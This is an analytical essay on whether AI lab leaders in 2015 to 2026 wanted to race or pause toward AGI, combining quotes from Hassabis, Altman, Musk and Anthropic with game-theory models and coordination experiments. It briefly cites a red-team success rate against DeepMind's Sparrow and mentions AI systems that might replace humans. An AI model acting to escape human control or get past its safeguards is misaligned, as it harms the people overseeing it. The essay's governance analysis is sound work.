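Martin Ford let his interviewees revise their edited transcripts, so Hassabis's 2018 remarks are more considered than an answer given on the spot. Hassabis said he was "very confident" that people could manage the risks of advanced AI. He expected that over the next decade most systems would stop being black boxes. Researchers would learn how to control them and what their mathematical limits were, which could lead to best practices and protocols. By 2022 he thought developers might have to stop raising performance to let understanding catch up, which suggests he had become less sure that understanding would keep up with capability as the field developed.

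Ford also asked Hassabis whether China's authoritarian government might give it an advantage in a race for AI. "I don't think it's a race in that sense," he replied. He said the researchers knew one another and published openly, and the Chinese company Tencent had built its own version of AlphaGo. He thought any future coordination, and perhaps regulation, had to be international, because it would not work if some countries refused to adopt it. He compared the problem to climate change.

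This answer was about China, so it doesn't show that Hassabis felt no rivalry with OpenAI. He was also speaking from a strong position, because he led DeepMind, which Ford described as the largest and best-funded project aimed specifically at AGI. In 2018 he cited open publication as evidence that there was no race, but later, in the TIME profile, he suggested that AI companies might soon have to stop publishing openly because "freeloaders", including some countries, were reading the research without contributing any.

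In July 2022, four months after the earlier podcast, he said in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Demis Hassabis* that large language models were "not ready" for deployment at scale. He said researchers didn't understand them well enough and still lacked the tools to analyse them and keep them within bounds. He wanted controlled tests instead of live experiments on the public, because a powerful AI could do a lot of harm before anyone fixed it. He also said that developers should, if they had the choice, begin with AI systems that were only tools and not conscious.

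Hassabis's proposed pause put no limit on what DeepMind was building that year. In the same interview, he described Gato, a single AI system that could carry out many kinds of task, as the company's most general agent so far. He said it could be scaled up massively and that DeepMind was doing so. This is consistent with what he told Fry, because he did not think any existing system was close to the gray zone.

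He also told Fridman that AI should "belong to humanity", and that no one person or organisation would run it. He hoped DeepMind would be among the first to reach AGI so that it could influence the outcome, since he expected AI systems to partly reflect their builders' values. The two views are compatible, but wanting that influence is a reason to stay ahead until the pause begins.

Hassabis said countries couldn't cooperate even on climate change. He hoped they might compete less once AI had made resources plentiful. If so, cooperation would become easier after AGI, which would be too late for the pause he proposed before it.

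Hassabis also thought delay had a downside. He told The Times Magazine that he would be "much more pessimistic" about the world's future if he didn't know AI was on the way, and he told Fry that he hoped AGI would help cure diseases such as Alzheimer's and provide a new source of renewable energy. This helps explain why he wanted to pause only when AGI was near. Stopping earlier would put off those benefits to study systems he considered fairly harmless.

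In the TIME profile, Hassabis made his most direct appeal to competitors. He said he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things", a reference to Facebook's old motto, and compared some AI developers to experimenters who don't realise they are holding dangerous material. The interview seems to have taken place after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, when Hassabis had a commercial reason to want rivals to slow down. But he had told Fridman much the same about language models in July, so he did not invent the argument in response to ChatGPT.

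### When the CERN comparison appears

Hassabis talked about gathering the best scientists in the 2022 podcast, but his answer about pausing referred to the Avengers, not CERN. People often describe him as a long-standing advocate of a CERN-like project, in which scientists from many countries would take the last steps to AGI together. He had made the CERN comparison by October 2023, when he told the Guardian that he would eventually like to see an equivalent of CERN for AI safety research. In August 2024, according to the notes in *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*, he answered a question about "Avengers assembled" by saying he still thought a "CERN for AI" was the best path for the final few years of work on AGI. "Still" implies that he had held the view for some time, but not that he had used the name in 2022.

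The psychologist Gary Marcus had made the comparison earlier, in a July 2017 New York Times article that proposed an international AI mission modelled on CERN. Marcus thought AI research was stuck and wanted a large joint project to get it moving. CERN has therefore served as a model both for speeding AI up and for making its last stage more careful, so someone who supports a "CERN for AI" does not necessarily support slowing down.

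Hassabis's version differs from DeepMind's single-project plan because he wanted countries to cooperate on building AGI with designs they knew to be safe, after which different people and countries could have their own. It also differs from CERN, whose founding convention requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. Hassabis thought AGI was too easy to misuse for that kind of openness. A joint AGI project would therefore have to decide which countries to admit and what to keep from the rest, decisions that particle physicists have largely avoided.

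### What the other leaders said

Legg had said on the same podcast a month earlier that he had long put the chance of AGI by around 2030 at about 50-50, and still found that reasonable. If he was right, the gray zone would begin within a few years. His colleague David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on learning by trial and error, said in that episode that a possible path all the way to AGI should be enough to make them "try really really hard".

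Altman wrote less about restraint than he had in 2015. In his March 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, he called the coming changes unstoppable and proposed taxing large companies and private land so that everyone would share in the wealth AI created. The essay did not repeat his earlier proposal for supervising the labs.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, worked on how governments could regulate AI. In 2019 he and Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. Governments would set the outcomes, and the regulators would compete to find good ways of achieving them. In 2021 Clark and Jess Whittlestone argued that governments should build their own ability to measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society. Neither proposal would have slowed the labs directly, but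 the second would have helped with a pause, because a government that measures AI systems could notice the gray zone without relying on a lab to announce it.

In March 2022, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, discussed related subjects in the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, including how to evaluate, monitor and govern AI and what to do with windfall profits from powerful systems. They had set up Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Suleyman predicted in a January 2018 *Wired* article that the ethics and social impact of AI would become one of that year's most pressing areas of research, but he was writing about AI already in use, not the approach to AGI.

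### The staged release of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage of text. OpenAI withheld the full version because it worried that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others online and produce spam. It published a paper and a much smaller model instead. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure it was the right one.

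In a staged release, a developer publishes a weak version, watches how people use it, then decides whether to publish a stronger one. Starting with the weak version matters because publication is irreversible. Hassabis said in 2024 that a company can "close the tap off" if someone misuses a model on its own servers, but can't recall one that people have downloaded. OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), on 5 November. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then.

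The full model therefore came out almost nine months late. Two Brown University graduates built and released a model of the same size that August, so the delay did not fully keep such a model from the public. Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity, and Altman has since said the worry was misplaced.

OpenAI's research did not slow down. In May 2020, 15 months after announcing GPT-2, it published a paper on GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers and sold access to it, saying this would bring in revenue and let it respond to misuse. The safety argument was sound, but because holding back the model also made money, OpenAI's refusal to give its models away after 2019 is poor evidence that it was willing to sacrifice anything for safety.

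### DeepMind publishes Chinchilla

DeepMind faced a similar choice about research in early 2022. Its Chinchilla paper showed that developers had been making their largest language models too big for the amount of text they were trained on. A smaller model trained on more text could do better with about the same computing power. Anyone who read the paper could build a more capable model for the same money.

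Hassabis told TIME that DeepMind's internal ethics board discussed whether publishing the method would be unethical, because less scrupulous companies might use it to release powerful systems without proper safeguards. DeepMind published it on 29 March, two weeks after the podcast about pausing. Hassabis said one reason was that "we weren't the only people to know".

This reason is weaker than it sounds. If one or two other labs had found the same result, keeping it secret would not have slowed them, but it might have slowed everyone else, including the less scrupulous companies that the board was worried about. But the result might have stayed secret for only a few months, and outside researchers benefited from the paper. DeepMind's decision shows that it had a process for considering restraint in research. The process led to publication in this case, which was close to the one Hassabis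 had described to Fry because it concerned the performance of AI systems.

### The chatbots held back in 2022

DeepMind and Anthropic both had chatbots before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In Mallaby's account, which Rosa Del Mar summarises in *Race Dynamics And Safety Coordination Failure* (2026), the labs were reluctant to release their chatbots because they could produce toxic text and state falsehoods as fact.

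DeepMind described its chatbot, Sparrow, in September 2022. In DeepMind's tests, Sparrow gave a plausible answer backed by evidence to 78% of factual questions, and people who tried to make it break its rules succeeded 8% of the time. Those results are respectable for a research project, but at those rates a chatbot with millions of users would give many bad answers. This supports Hassabis's statement in July that such models weren't ready.

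Mallaby also gives a less flattering explanation for DeepMind's late start. DeepMind gave language models a low priority after Google researchers invented the Transformer, the design behind them, in 2017. Hassabis doubted that a system could become generally intelligent from text alone, and changed his mind only after seeing GPT-3 in 2020. This could explain why DeepMind was behind OpenAI in 2020, but not why it kept a working chatbot in the laboratory in late 2022. By the time of the TIME profile, Hassabis was considering a private test in 2023 and wanted to add features that ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources, so he had reason to delay both out of caution and to improve the product.

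Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It explained the decision in a March 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, writing that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and was careful about even demonstrating advanced ones. It began to offer Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

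Of all these cases, Anthropic's comes closest to restraint for the sake of slowing the race, because it said it was concerned about the effect on other labs as well as on users. Anthropic may also have given up a lot by holding back. ChatGPT gained a million users in five days and made OpenAI the best-known AI company in the world, a position Anthropic might have had first. That would make the decision evidence that Anthropic wanted to slow the race, since a lab without that preference wouldn't have given up so much. But OpenAI itself did not expect ChatGPT to be so popular, so Anthropic probably didn't know how much it was giving up.

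Neither company slowed its research. DeepMind published Chinchilla, Gato and Sparrow in 2022. Anthropic kept training Claude, and in April and December of that year it published methods for making chatbots more helpful and less harmful. Other developers could use these methods to build better products.

The labs had made some attempt at common rules for release. In June 2022 OpenAI and two smaller companies, Cohere and AI21 Labs, published joint recommendations for deploying language models, which Anthropic supported. The companies asked developers to forbid misuse, test for harms and share what they learned, but set no common standard for when a chatbot was ready. The labs had no agreement on when to release chatbots, but by Mallaby's account, OpenAI's rivals saw the release of ChatGPT as opportunistic and unfair, and Hassabis said OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on our front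 lawn".

Anthropic's silence about holding back its chatbot may even have hastened the release of ChatGPT. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in the Atlantic in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders hurried to release ChatGPT partly because they had heard that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. Anthropic did not publicly explain until March 2023 that it had been choosing to wait.

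## Whether the statements made before 2023 describe an assurance game

By the end of 2022, Hassabis, Altman, Musk and Brockman had each warned, in public or in private, that a hurried race to AGI could end badly. A leader in an assurance game would give such warnings, but so would one who planned to overtake any rival that slowed down in response. In 2019, Askell and colleagues considered it an open question whether an AI race would lead labs to make choices that left all of them worse off.

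The assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma differ only in the payoff for racing while rivals are careful. That payoff is 3 points in the assurance game and 5 in the prisoner's dilemma, while mutual care is worth 4 in both. To tell the games apart, we need to know whether a leader would rather be careful or race when rivals are careful.

### What each leader's words imply

The table ranks the four outcomes for each leader, with 1 as the best. A question mark means the rank is largely a guess.

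| Leader | All careful | Racing alone | All racing | Careful alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hassabis** | 1?: suggested in 2017 that the leading labs might agree on three years of checks | 2?: no statement | 3: warned in 2017 of a "harmful race to the finish" | 4?: no statement, but hoped in 2022 that DeepMind would be among the first to reach AGI |
| **Altman** | 2?: asked every government in 2015 to regulate superhuman AI | 1?: wanted rules that would "speed up the good guys" | 3: told Musk in 2015 that AI was almost certainly coming, so someone other than Google should build it first | 4: the same email |
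| **Musk** | 1 or 2: asked in 2017 for a pause for "all the teams in the game" | 1 or 2: no statement | 3: said in 2017 that companies had to race | 4: said in 2017 that competition would crush a company that held back |
| **Brockman** | 1?: wanted OpenAI to put more effort into safety in 2018 | 2?: no statement | 4: refused in 2018 to risk the world in a "down-to-the-wire race" | 3?: wrote that it "doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" |

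Dario Amodei, Legg and Suleyman talked about risk or oversight, but left too little evidence for a ranking.

The evidence is thinnest on how labs would value racing alone, which separates an assurance game from a prisoner's dilemma. Only Altman's remark about the good guys bears on this, and it is weak evidence for a prisoner's dilemma because a lab can be fast and careful at once. Nobody said what they would do if their rivals had already slowed down.

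Before 2023 no leader plainly said "we will slow down if you do", although Hassabis came close at Asilomar. This counts slightly against the assurance game, because a leader with those payoffs had a good reason to make the offer. It might have brought rivals along, and making it had no downside. But interviewers seldom asked, and most of the leaders thought AGI was years away.

Rivals at the time had even less evidence, because Brockman's email and Altman's letters to Musk became public only years later. Without them, the table would have no row for Brockman and would lack the last two entries in Altman's row.

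Brockman's ranking doesn't fit any of the three games. If he meant that losing to Google was better than a reckless race, then being careful alone beats mutual racing. If we swap those two payoffs in the assurance game, being careful alone is worth 2 and mutual racing 0. The expected payoff is then 2*p* + 2 for care and 3*p* for racing, where *p* is the chance that the rival is careful, so care is always the better choice. With the same swap in the prisoner's dilemma, the expected payoff for racing is 5*p*, and care is better only when *p* is below 2/3. Game theorists call the swapped prisoner's dilemma Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other. In Chicken, a lab becomes more willing to be careful as its rival looks more likely to race.

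OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful leader would make sense for a lab with either of these rankings. However, Brockman was imagining a Google that won safely, whereas a lab that is the only careful one may lose to a careless competitor.

### Regulation and the wish to lead

A call for regulation fits both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, because in either game a law that made every lab careful would raise each lab's payoff from 2 to 4. Askell and colleagues add that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt, so a leader's choice of a strict rule over a mild one doesn't show which game the leader was describing either.

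A leader's attitude to exemptions would be more informative. Suppose a law binds every rival but exempts lab A. In the assurance game, A would still choose to be careful, for 4 points instead of 3, so it would gain nothing from the exemption. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would use the exemption to race and get 5. Musk co-chaired OpenAI when he asked for a pause that covered all the teams, which is some evidence that he saw an assurance game. But no government had proposed such a rule in 2017, so he had no exemption to seek.

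A leader who wants a single project, but only under their own control, fits the contest over leadership better than the other two games. In those, a lab's payoff depends on how carefully everyone works, so a leader would have no reason to refuse a place in a careful rival's project. Hassabis wanted the best researchers at DeepMind. Musk tried to buy DeepMind, then proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla. Both spoke about the danger of the wrong person controlling AGI at least as much as about the danger of rushing.

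Musk may not have wanted a joint project. *Book review*, a commentary on Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, quotes Mallaby's judgement that by 2015 Musk would rather nobody built AI than have somebody else build it. In the contest over leadership, joining the rival's project is worth 2 and splitting is worth nothing, so even a stubborn leader has a reason to give in eventually. But a leader who considers joining worse than splitting should insist on their own project, even if they are certain the rival will refuse.

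Musk describes his motive differently. He said in July 2026 that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total control of AI, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). But in 2017 he told his co-founders that he wanted initial control of OpenAI. Someone who only wanted a counterweight should have been content to let other people run it, so his later account is hard to accept as the whole explanation.

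Whether the race was avoidable depends partly on which of these games the labs were playing. Mallaby leans towards thinking it was inevitable. *Book review* disagrees, arguing that countries more hostile to each other than the United States and China have agreed on nuclear treaties, and that Altman and Musk seem to have started the race for reasons unrelated to China. The reviewer would have a strong case if the labs were in an assurance game, because mutual care is stable once they reach it. If they were in a contest over leadership, they would first have had to agree on who was in charge.

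### Leaders who did not share the wish

Some powerful people in the industry saw little need for restraint. The most important was Larry Page, who had authority over DeepMind because he ran Alphabet, Google's parent company, until December 2019.

Page and Musk argued about whether it would be bad for machines to replace people. Musk said that without safeguards AI systems might replace humans entirely, and thought Page too "cavalier" about this, according to Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, as summarised in Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*. Isaacson dates the argument to 2013, but The New York Times dates it to 2015, according to IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'*. In the Times's version, Page expected humans to merge with machines, and many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources and the best to win.

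Max Tegmark, who moderated the Asilomar panel, gives a similar account of Page's views in his book *Life 3.0*. According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Page argued passionately that digital life was the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and that restraining it would be wrong. Isaacson had Musk's cooperation, and Musk had funded Tegmark's institute, so neither writer is a fully independent witness. Their accounts agree on what Page believed but differ on the dates.

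Mark Zuckerberg dismissed the danger itself. In July 2017, eight days after Musk spoke to the US governors, he said in a Facebook live broadcast that it was "pretty irresponsible" to drum up doomsday scenarios about AI. He had already refused DeepMind's safety conditions in 2014. Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI research, also doubted the danger. In a 2019 *Scientific American* essay, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people want to dominate others because of how humans evolved, and that an AI, which did not evolve, would not develop that drive by itself.

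Page and Zuckerberg would both keep racing, but for different reasons. If Page didn't regard replacement by machines as a loss, building AGI was worthwhile to him at any risk short of certainty. Zuckerberg and LeCun presumably thought the chance of losing control was tiny. At a 0.1% risk, a leader would want to hold back only if catastrophe were more than 999 times as bad as winning was good.

A serious accident might have changed Zuckerberg's mind, because it would have been evidence about the risk. It would have done less to change Page's, since his disagreement with Musk was partly about what is worth protecting.

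Leaders who see no danger may have the payoffs of Deadlock, in which both players do better if both race than if both take care. In each round of the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a player gets 2.4 for being unsafe alone, 2 if both are unsafe, 1 if both are safe and 0.6 for being safe alone. Leaving aside the risk of disaster, a law that enforced safety would lower each player's payoff from 2 to 1 per round, so someone with those payoffs would oppose it. A sincere call for regulation is therefore evidence that a leader doesn't have Deadlock payoffs, but it doesn't show whether the leader is in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma.

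### What one such player does to the others

Suppose lab A has the payoffs of the assurance game, but thinks there is a chance *u* that its rival sees no danger and will race whatever happens. If the rival sees the danger, A thinks it will be careful with probability *s*. A should be careful only if (1 − *u*)*s* is above 2/3. With *u* at 10%, *s* must be above 74%, and with *u* at 20%, above 83%. Once *u* reaches one-third, A should race even if it is certain that a rival who sees the danger will be careful.

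DeepMind's rivals could be in this position even if they trusted Hassabis completely, because they also had to consider whether Page would let him slow down. For Musk, who had argued with Page in person, *u* was presumably high. Any assurance from Hassabis about DeepMind's intentions would have done little to lower it, because he could not speak for Google.

The effect also spreads to people who have never met the careless player. If Musk starts a lab because he distrusts Page, Hassabis has a new competitor in a hurry. Hassabis may be sure that Musk fears AGI as much as he does, but still expect him to race. A third lab then has two racing rivals to worry about, although only Page is unconcerned in this example.

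How much such a person matters depends on how close their company is to the lead. A careless lab five years behind can do little harm to a careful leader who needs two years for safety work. Zuckerberg's dismissal was less of a problem in 2017 than Page's views, because Google owned the lab that many people thought was ahead.

### Aumann's argument about promises

Even among leaders who all feared AGI, a promise to be careful might have meant very little. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that talk should have no effect in games like the assurance game. With the payoffs used here, a lab that plans to be careful gets 4 if its rival is careful and 0 if the rival races, so it wants the rival to believe it will be careful. A lab that plans to race gets 3 if its rival is careful and 2 if the rival races, so it wants the rival to believe the same thing. Either kind of lab will promise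 to be careful, so the rival learns nothing from the promise.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, separate two tests that a promise can pass or fail. A promise is self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only when it was true. The games give different results:

- **Assurance game:** a promise of care is self-committing, because a lab does best by being careful when it expects its rival to be careful. It is not self-signalling, for Aumann's reason.
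- **Prisoner's dilemma:** the promise fails both tests. The lab would rather race even if the rival believed it.
- **Contest over leadership:** "we will build our own project" passes both tests, because a lab wants its rival to believe this only if it really means to go ahead.

However, an announcement can pass both tests without settling a contest over leadership. If each side credibly announces that it will lead, the announcements cancel out. Farrell and Rabin compare this to two people on a pavement who keep stepping into each other's path. DeepMind and OpenAI readily convinced each other that they meant to build AGI.

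Farrell and Rabin agree that Aumann's argument about the assurance game has force, but suspect that talk would still help a good deal. People who share a language usually take a statement at face value first, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. If A promises to be careful and expects B to believe it, A also expects B to be careful, which makes being careful A's best choice. The promise can therefore create the trust that gives A a reason to keep it, but it may not.

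They give a business example that is very close to a conditional slowdown, in which one of two competing companies tells the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." A company that intends to cheat would make the same proposal, since it profits when its rival cuts output. Competition law nevertheless discourages such conversations between rivals, because experience suggests that they can work. The proposal would be informative if cheating led to retaliation so severe that a cheat would rather never have made it.

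### What happened when people played the game

*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness 2000) tested Aumann's argument about whether people believe such promises on 252 people in Barcelona, nearly all of them university students. In the main version, one player in each anonymous pair wrote down which move they intended to make. The other read the message, and then both chose their moves. They played ten rounds with changing partners and earned about $10 on average.

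Charness used three sets of stag hunt payoffs. In one of them, cooperating was the better choice only if a player thought their partner was more than two-thirds likely to cooperate, the same threshold as in the assurance game here. Pairs in that version reached the best joint result in 84% of rounds with a message and 21% without one.

*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) reported a less hopeful result from an experiment with 160 people in Manchester. Both players announced their intentions at the same time, by computer. In one game, a player who meant to play safe had nothing to gain by misleading the other. In a second game, that player earned 900 points instead of 700 if the other cooperated, and so had the motive to mislead that Aumann described.

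| Experiment | Messages | Rounds ending in the best joint result |
|---|---|---|
| Charness, stag hunt | None | 16% |
| Charness, stag hunt | One player promises, then both choose | 86% |
| Charness, stag hunt | One player chooses before promising | 38% |
| Charness, prisoner's dilemma | One player promises, then both choose | 2% |
| Clark and colleagues, no motive to mislead | None | 2% |
| Clark and colleagues, no motive to mislead | Both promise, then choose | 70% |
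| Clark and colleagues, motive to mislead | None | 5.5% |
| Clark and colleagues, motive to mislead | Both promise, then choose | 18.5% |

In Manchester, when both players promised to cooperate, both did so 93% of the time in the game without a motive to mislead and 25% of the time in the game with one. This supports Aumann. But when Charness used the second game's payoffs in Barcelona, with a written message from only one player, both players cooperated in 84% of rounds. The payoffs alone therefore can't explain the difference. The students may have differed, or people may trust one clear message more than two simultaneous ones. The lab leaders' situation was closer to Manchester's, since several of them were speaking at once and none only listened.

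The order of acting and speaking also mattered. When senders had to choose before writing their message, the best result was much less common, and Charness could not distinguish those rounds from rounds with no message using the strictest statistical test. In 2015 Altman proposed delaying the letter on regulation until OpenAI was under way, so rivals would have heard his call for limits after he had entered the race. Hassabis made his 2022 remarks about a pause before the choice they concerned, so they had a better chance of influencing others.

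Unlike the labs, the students knew which game their partner was playing. In Charness's stag hunt, about 95% of senders promised to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, 79% did, but hardly any of them kept their word. Suppose a lab leader thinks a rival is equally likely to have either set of payoffs. At the students' rates, hearing a promise raises the chance that the rival has the assurance payoffs from 50% to only 55%.

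The leader must then judge whether the rival will keep the promise. Senders kept their promises 94% of the time in the stag hunt and 10% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. Combining these figures, the leader should expect care with a probability of about 56%, which is below the two-thirds needed. For the promise to make care worthwhile, the leader would have to be about 63% sure of the rival's good intentions beforehand. These rates come from students playing for small sums and may not apply to lab leaders, but the calculation shows why promises can work well in experiments and still do little for companies that doubt one another's motives.

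### Why larger groups fail

In Charness's experiment, each player had only one other person to worry about. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports a well-known experiment on the same problem in groups of 14 to 16 students. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes the design. Each student chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, and received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort.

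Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. But a student who chose 7 earned only 10 cents if even one other person chose 1. Everyone could see that 7 was best for the group, yet within ten rounds 72% of the students had dropped to 1. When the experimenters put students in fixed pairs with the same payoffs, 90% reached 7 within seven rounds.

As in the example of the five labs, a larger group requires more trust in each member. If the others will choose either 7 or 1, a student in a pair needs to be 50% sure that the partner will choose 7. In a group of 15, each of the other 14 must be about 95% likely to choose 7, if they decide independently. Students in fixed pairs could also learn from experience that their partner was reliable.

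In one variation, the experimenters made effort free for a while, so students risked nothing by choosing 7, and 96% were choosing it by the fifth round. After the experimenters restored the cost, 84% were choosing 1 within five rounds, despite having just seen the group cooperate. Before ChatGPT, a lab gave up fairly little by delaying a product that nobody expected to be popular. A habit of caution from those years might not have lasted once labs had more to lose by delaying.

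In *When and Why?*, Devetag and Ortmann (2006) reviewed later experiments and concluded that such failures are probably the exception. Groups did better when they could talk, when effort cost less and when players met the same people repeatedly. Groups that started small and added members slowly also did better, provided the newcomers knew the group had a record of cooperation.

Some of this is encouraging for the labs, because they were few and their leaders knew one another. But the group didn't grow in the way that helped, because OpenAI and Anthropic both began as competitors, and the existing labs had no agreement to slow down that either could have joined.

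### Evidence that would have separated the games

An offer to slow down from a lab that believed it was ahead would have been much better evidence of an assurance game than a general warning. A lab that is behind gains from almost any pause because it can use the time to catch up, while the leader risks its advantage. Hassabis's suggestion of three years of checks therefore deserves more weight than similar words from Musk that year, since DeepMind thought it was well ahead and Musk thought OpenAI was losing. But Hassabis was talking about what labs might do one day, and he didn't offer to start.

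Even an offer from the leader could have been a trick to make rivals relax. It would have been more convincing if the lab had first let outsiders inspect its strongest systems, and said exactly what it would stop doing and what it needed to see from others. A lab in a prisoner's dilemma might still have agreed to this to get its rivals to hold back, but inspectors would have made it much harder to race in secret afterwards.

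Hassabis could have offered to put DeepMind's researchers into a project that someone else ran, or Musk could have supported DeepMind's ethics board without asking for a lab of his own. Either act would have shown that the man who took it valued a careful joint project more than leading it.

The most direct test is how a lab behaves when it knows a rival is holding back. The labs came close to this test in 2022, when Anthropic was holding back its chatbot and OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT because of a rumour, false according to *Book review*, that Anthropic was about to release. The rush doesn't show that OpenAI was in a prisoner's dilemma, where a lab would hurry regardless, because a lab in an assurance game would also hurry if it believed the rumour. If Anthropic had announced that it would hold back its chatbot as long as OpenAI did the same, OpenAI's response would have been better evidence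 of its preferences than its Charter.

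## 2023 to August 2026: refusals to pause and conditional support for one

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google's managers declared a "code red" before the end of the year. In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest billions more dollars in OpenAI, and in February it added OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, a day before Microsoft's launch and opened it to the public in March.

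On 20 April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI lab, and put Hassabis in charge. The merger was meant to help Google catch up with OpenAI, whereas DeepMind's founders had once hoped to gather the best researchers in one organisation so that they could take their time. The combined lab's first large joint project, the language model Gemini, came out that December. At Davos in January 2026, according to a World Economic Forum transcript, Hassabis said Google had needed to recover the "intensity and focus" of a startup. He called Google DeepMind the company's engine room and said it was getting used to putting new models into products faster and faster.

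ChatGPT also changed what a lab could expect to gain by racing. In the assurance game, the more a lab gains by racing while its rival is careful, the more its leader needs to trust the rival before being careful too. Hassabis or Amodei could have wanted both sides to be careful as much as before and still been less willing to risk being careful themselves.

### OpenAI's proposals in 2023

OpenAI now had the most popular AI product and, from March 2023, the strongest publicly available language model, GPT-4. An offer to slow down would therefore have mattered more from OpenAI than from its rivals.

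Altman came fairly close to supporting a pause in a February 2023 essay about planning for AGI, which OpenAI published. He wrote that AGI developers would probably need to coordinate "to slow down at critical junctures". He thought AI that could speed up its own development might bring major changes very quickly, and that a slower transition would be easier to make safe. He added that society might need the extra time to adapt even if engineers had solved the technical problems.

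He also said labs should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. At some point, he thought, they might need an independent review before starting to train one, and the most advanced labs might agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. He wanted public standards for when to stop a training run or withdraw a model, and wanted major governments to have some knowledge of the largest runs.

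In 2015 Altman had wanted regulators to "speed up the good guys", whereas a limit on the most advanced labs would have applied to OpenAI before almost anyone else. But he didn't say when "at some point" would come, or what OpenAI would do if other labs refused. In the same essay he defended releasing increasingly powerful models, arguing that people adjust better to gradual change. He said OpenAI would change this practice significantly if the harm from releases began to outweigh the benefits, and gave "accelerating an unsafe race" as one such harm. Google had declared its code red two months earlier, so a critic could say that ChatGPT had already accelerated such a race.

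Altman, Brockman and Sutskever went further in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, published on 22 May 2023. They thought AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, and that the leading labs would need to coordinate before anyone built superintelligence. They suggested that major governments could set up a project that many of the existing labs would join, or that the labs could agree to limit how much the strongest AI improved each year.

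A joint government project would be one answer to the contest over leadership, because no lab would have to join a rival's project, but governments would have to agree on who ran it. A yearly limit would leave the labs separate and would never require them to stop. If labs that would otherwise quadruple the computing power behind their largest models every year agreed to double it instead, each year's growth would take two years. After two years, they would have 4 times as much computing power as at the start instead of 16 times.

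The limit would apply to capability "at the frontier", meaning the level of the strongest models, so a lab behind the leader could keep improving at full speed until it caught up. OpenAI was the leader, so this was a fairly generous suggestion. But the company's founders didn't give a figure for the limit or a starting date, or offer to follow it before the others agreed.

OpenAI's founders also wanted an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict how developers used dangerous systems. Companies could voluntarily adopt parts of this first, and individual countries could follow. Weaker models would be exempt because the founders thought the risks of existing systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies.

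They gave two reasons for building superintelligence at all: it would make the world much better, and stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", which might still fail. The second reason is in some tension with their plan for inspections. A yearly limit would also need monitoring, and they expected the cost of building superintelligence to fall every year, which would make projects harder to find. They answered that inspectors could track computing power and energy use. That would work best while only a few very large data centres could build superintelligence, which is a reason to start tracking early.

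Six days before the proposal came out, Altman told a US Senate committee that he would create an agency to license the most powerful AI systems. Two years later he told another Senate committee that it would be disastrous if companies had to get government approval before releasing powerful AI. The two positions are compatible if he thought no system had yet reached the level that needed a licence, but he had become much less keen on licensing.

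### The letter asking for a pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit.

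The letter quotes Altman's sentence about limiting the growth of computing power, followed by "We agree. That point is now." It eventually received 31,810 signatures, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign it.

Many objectors doubted that a pause was possible. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, agreed that it was "sort of a collective action problem", according to Fortune (2023), and thought the organisers had probably meant to start a conversation. Geoffrey Hinton argued that if the research didn't happen in the United States, it would happen in China. Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, called the proposal "not plausibly implementable". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, also refused to sign, because he thought the letter asked for far too little. He wanted governments to ban the most advanced AI development and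 to be willing to bomb data centres that broke the ban.

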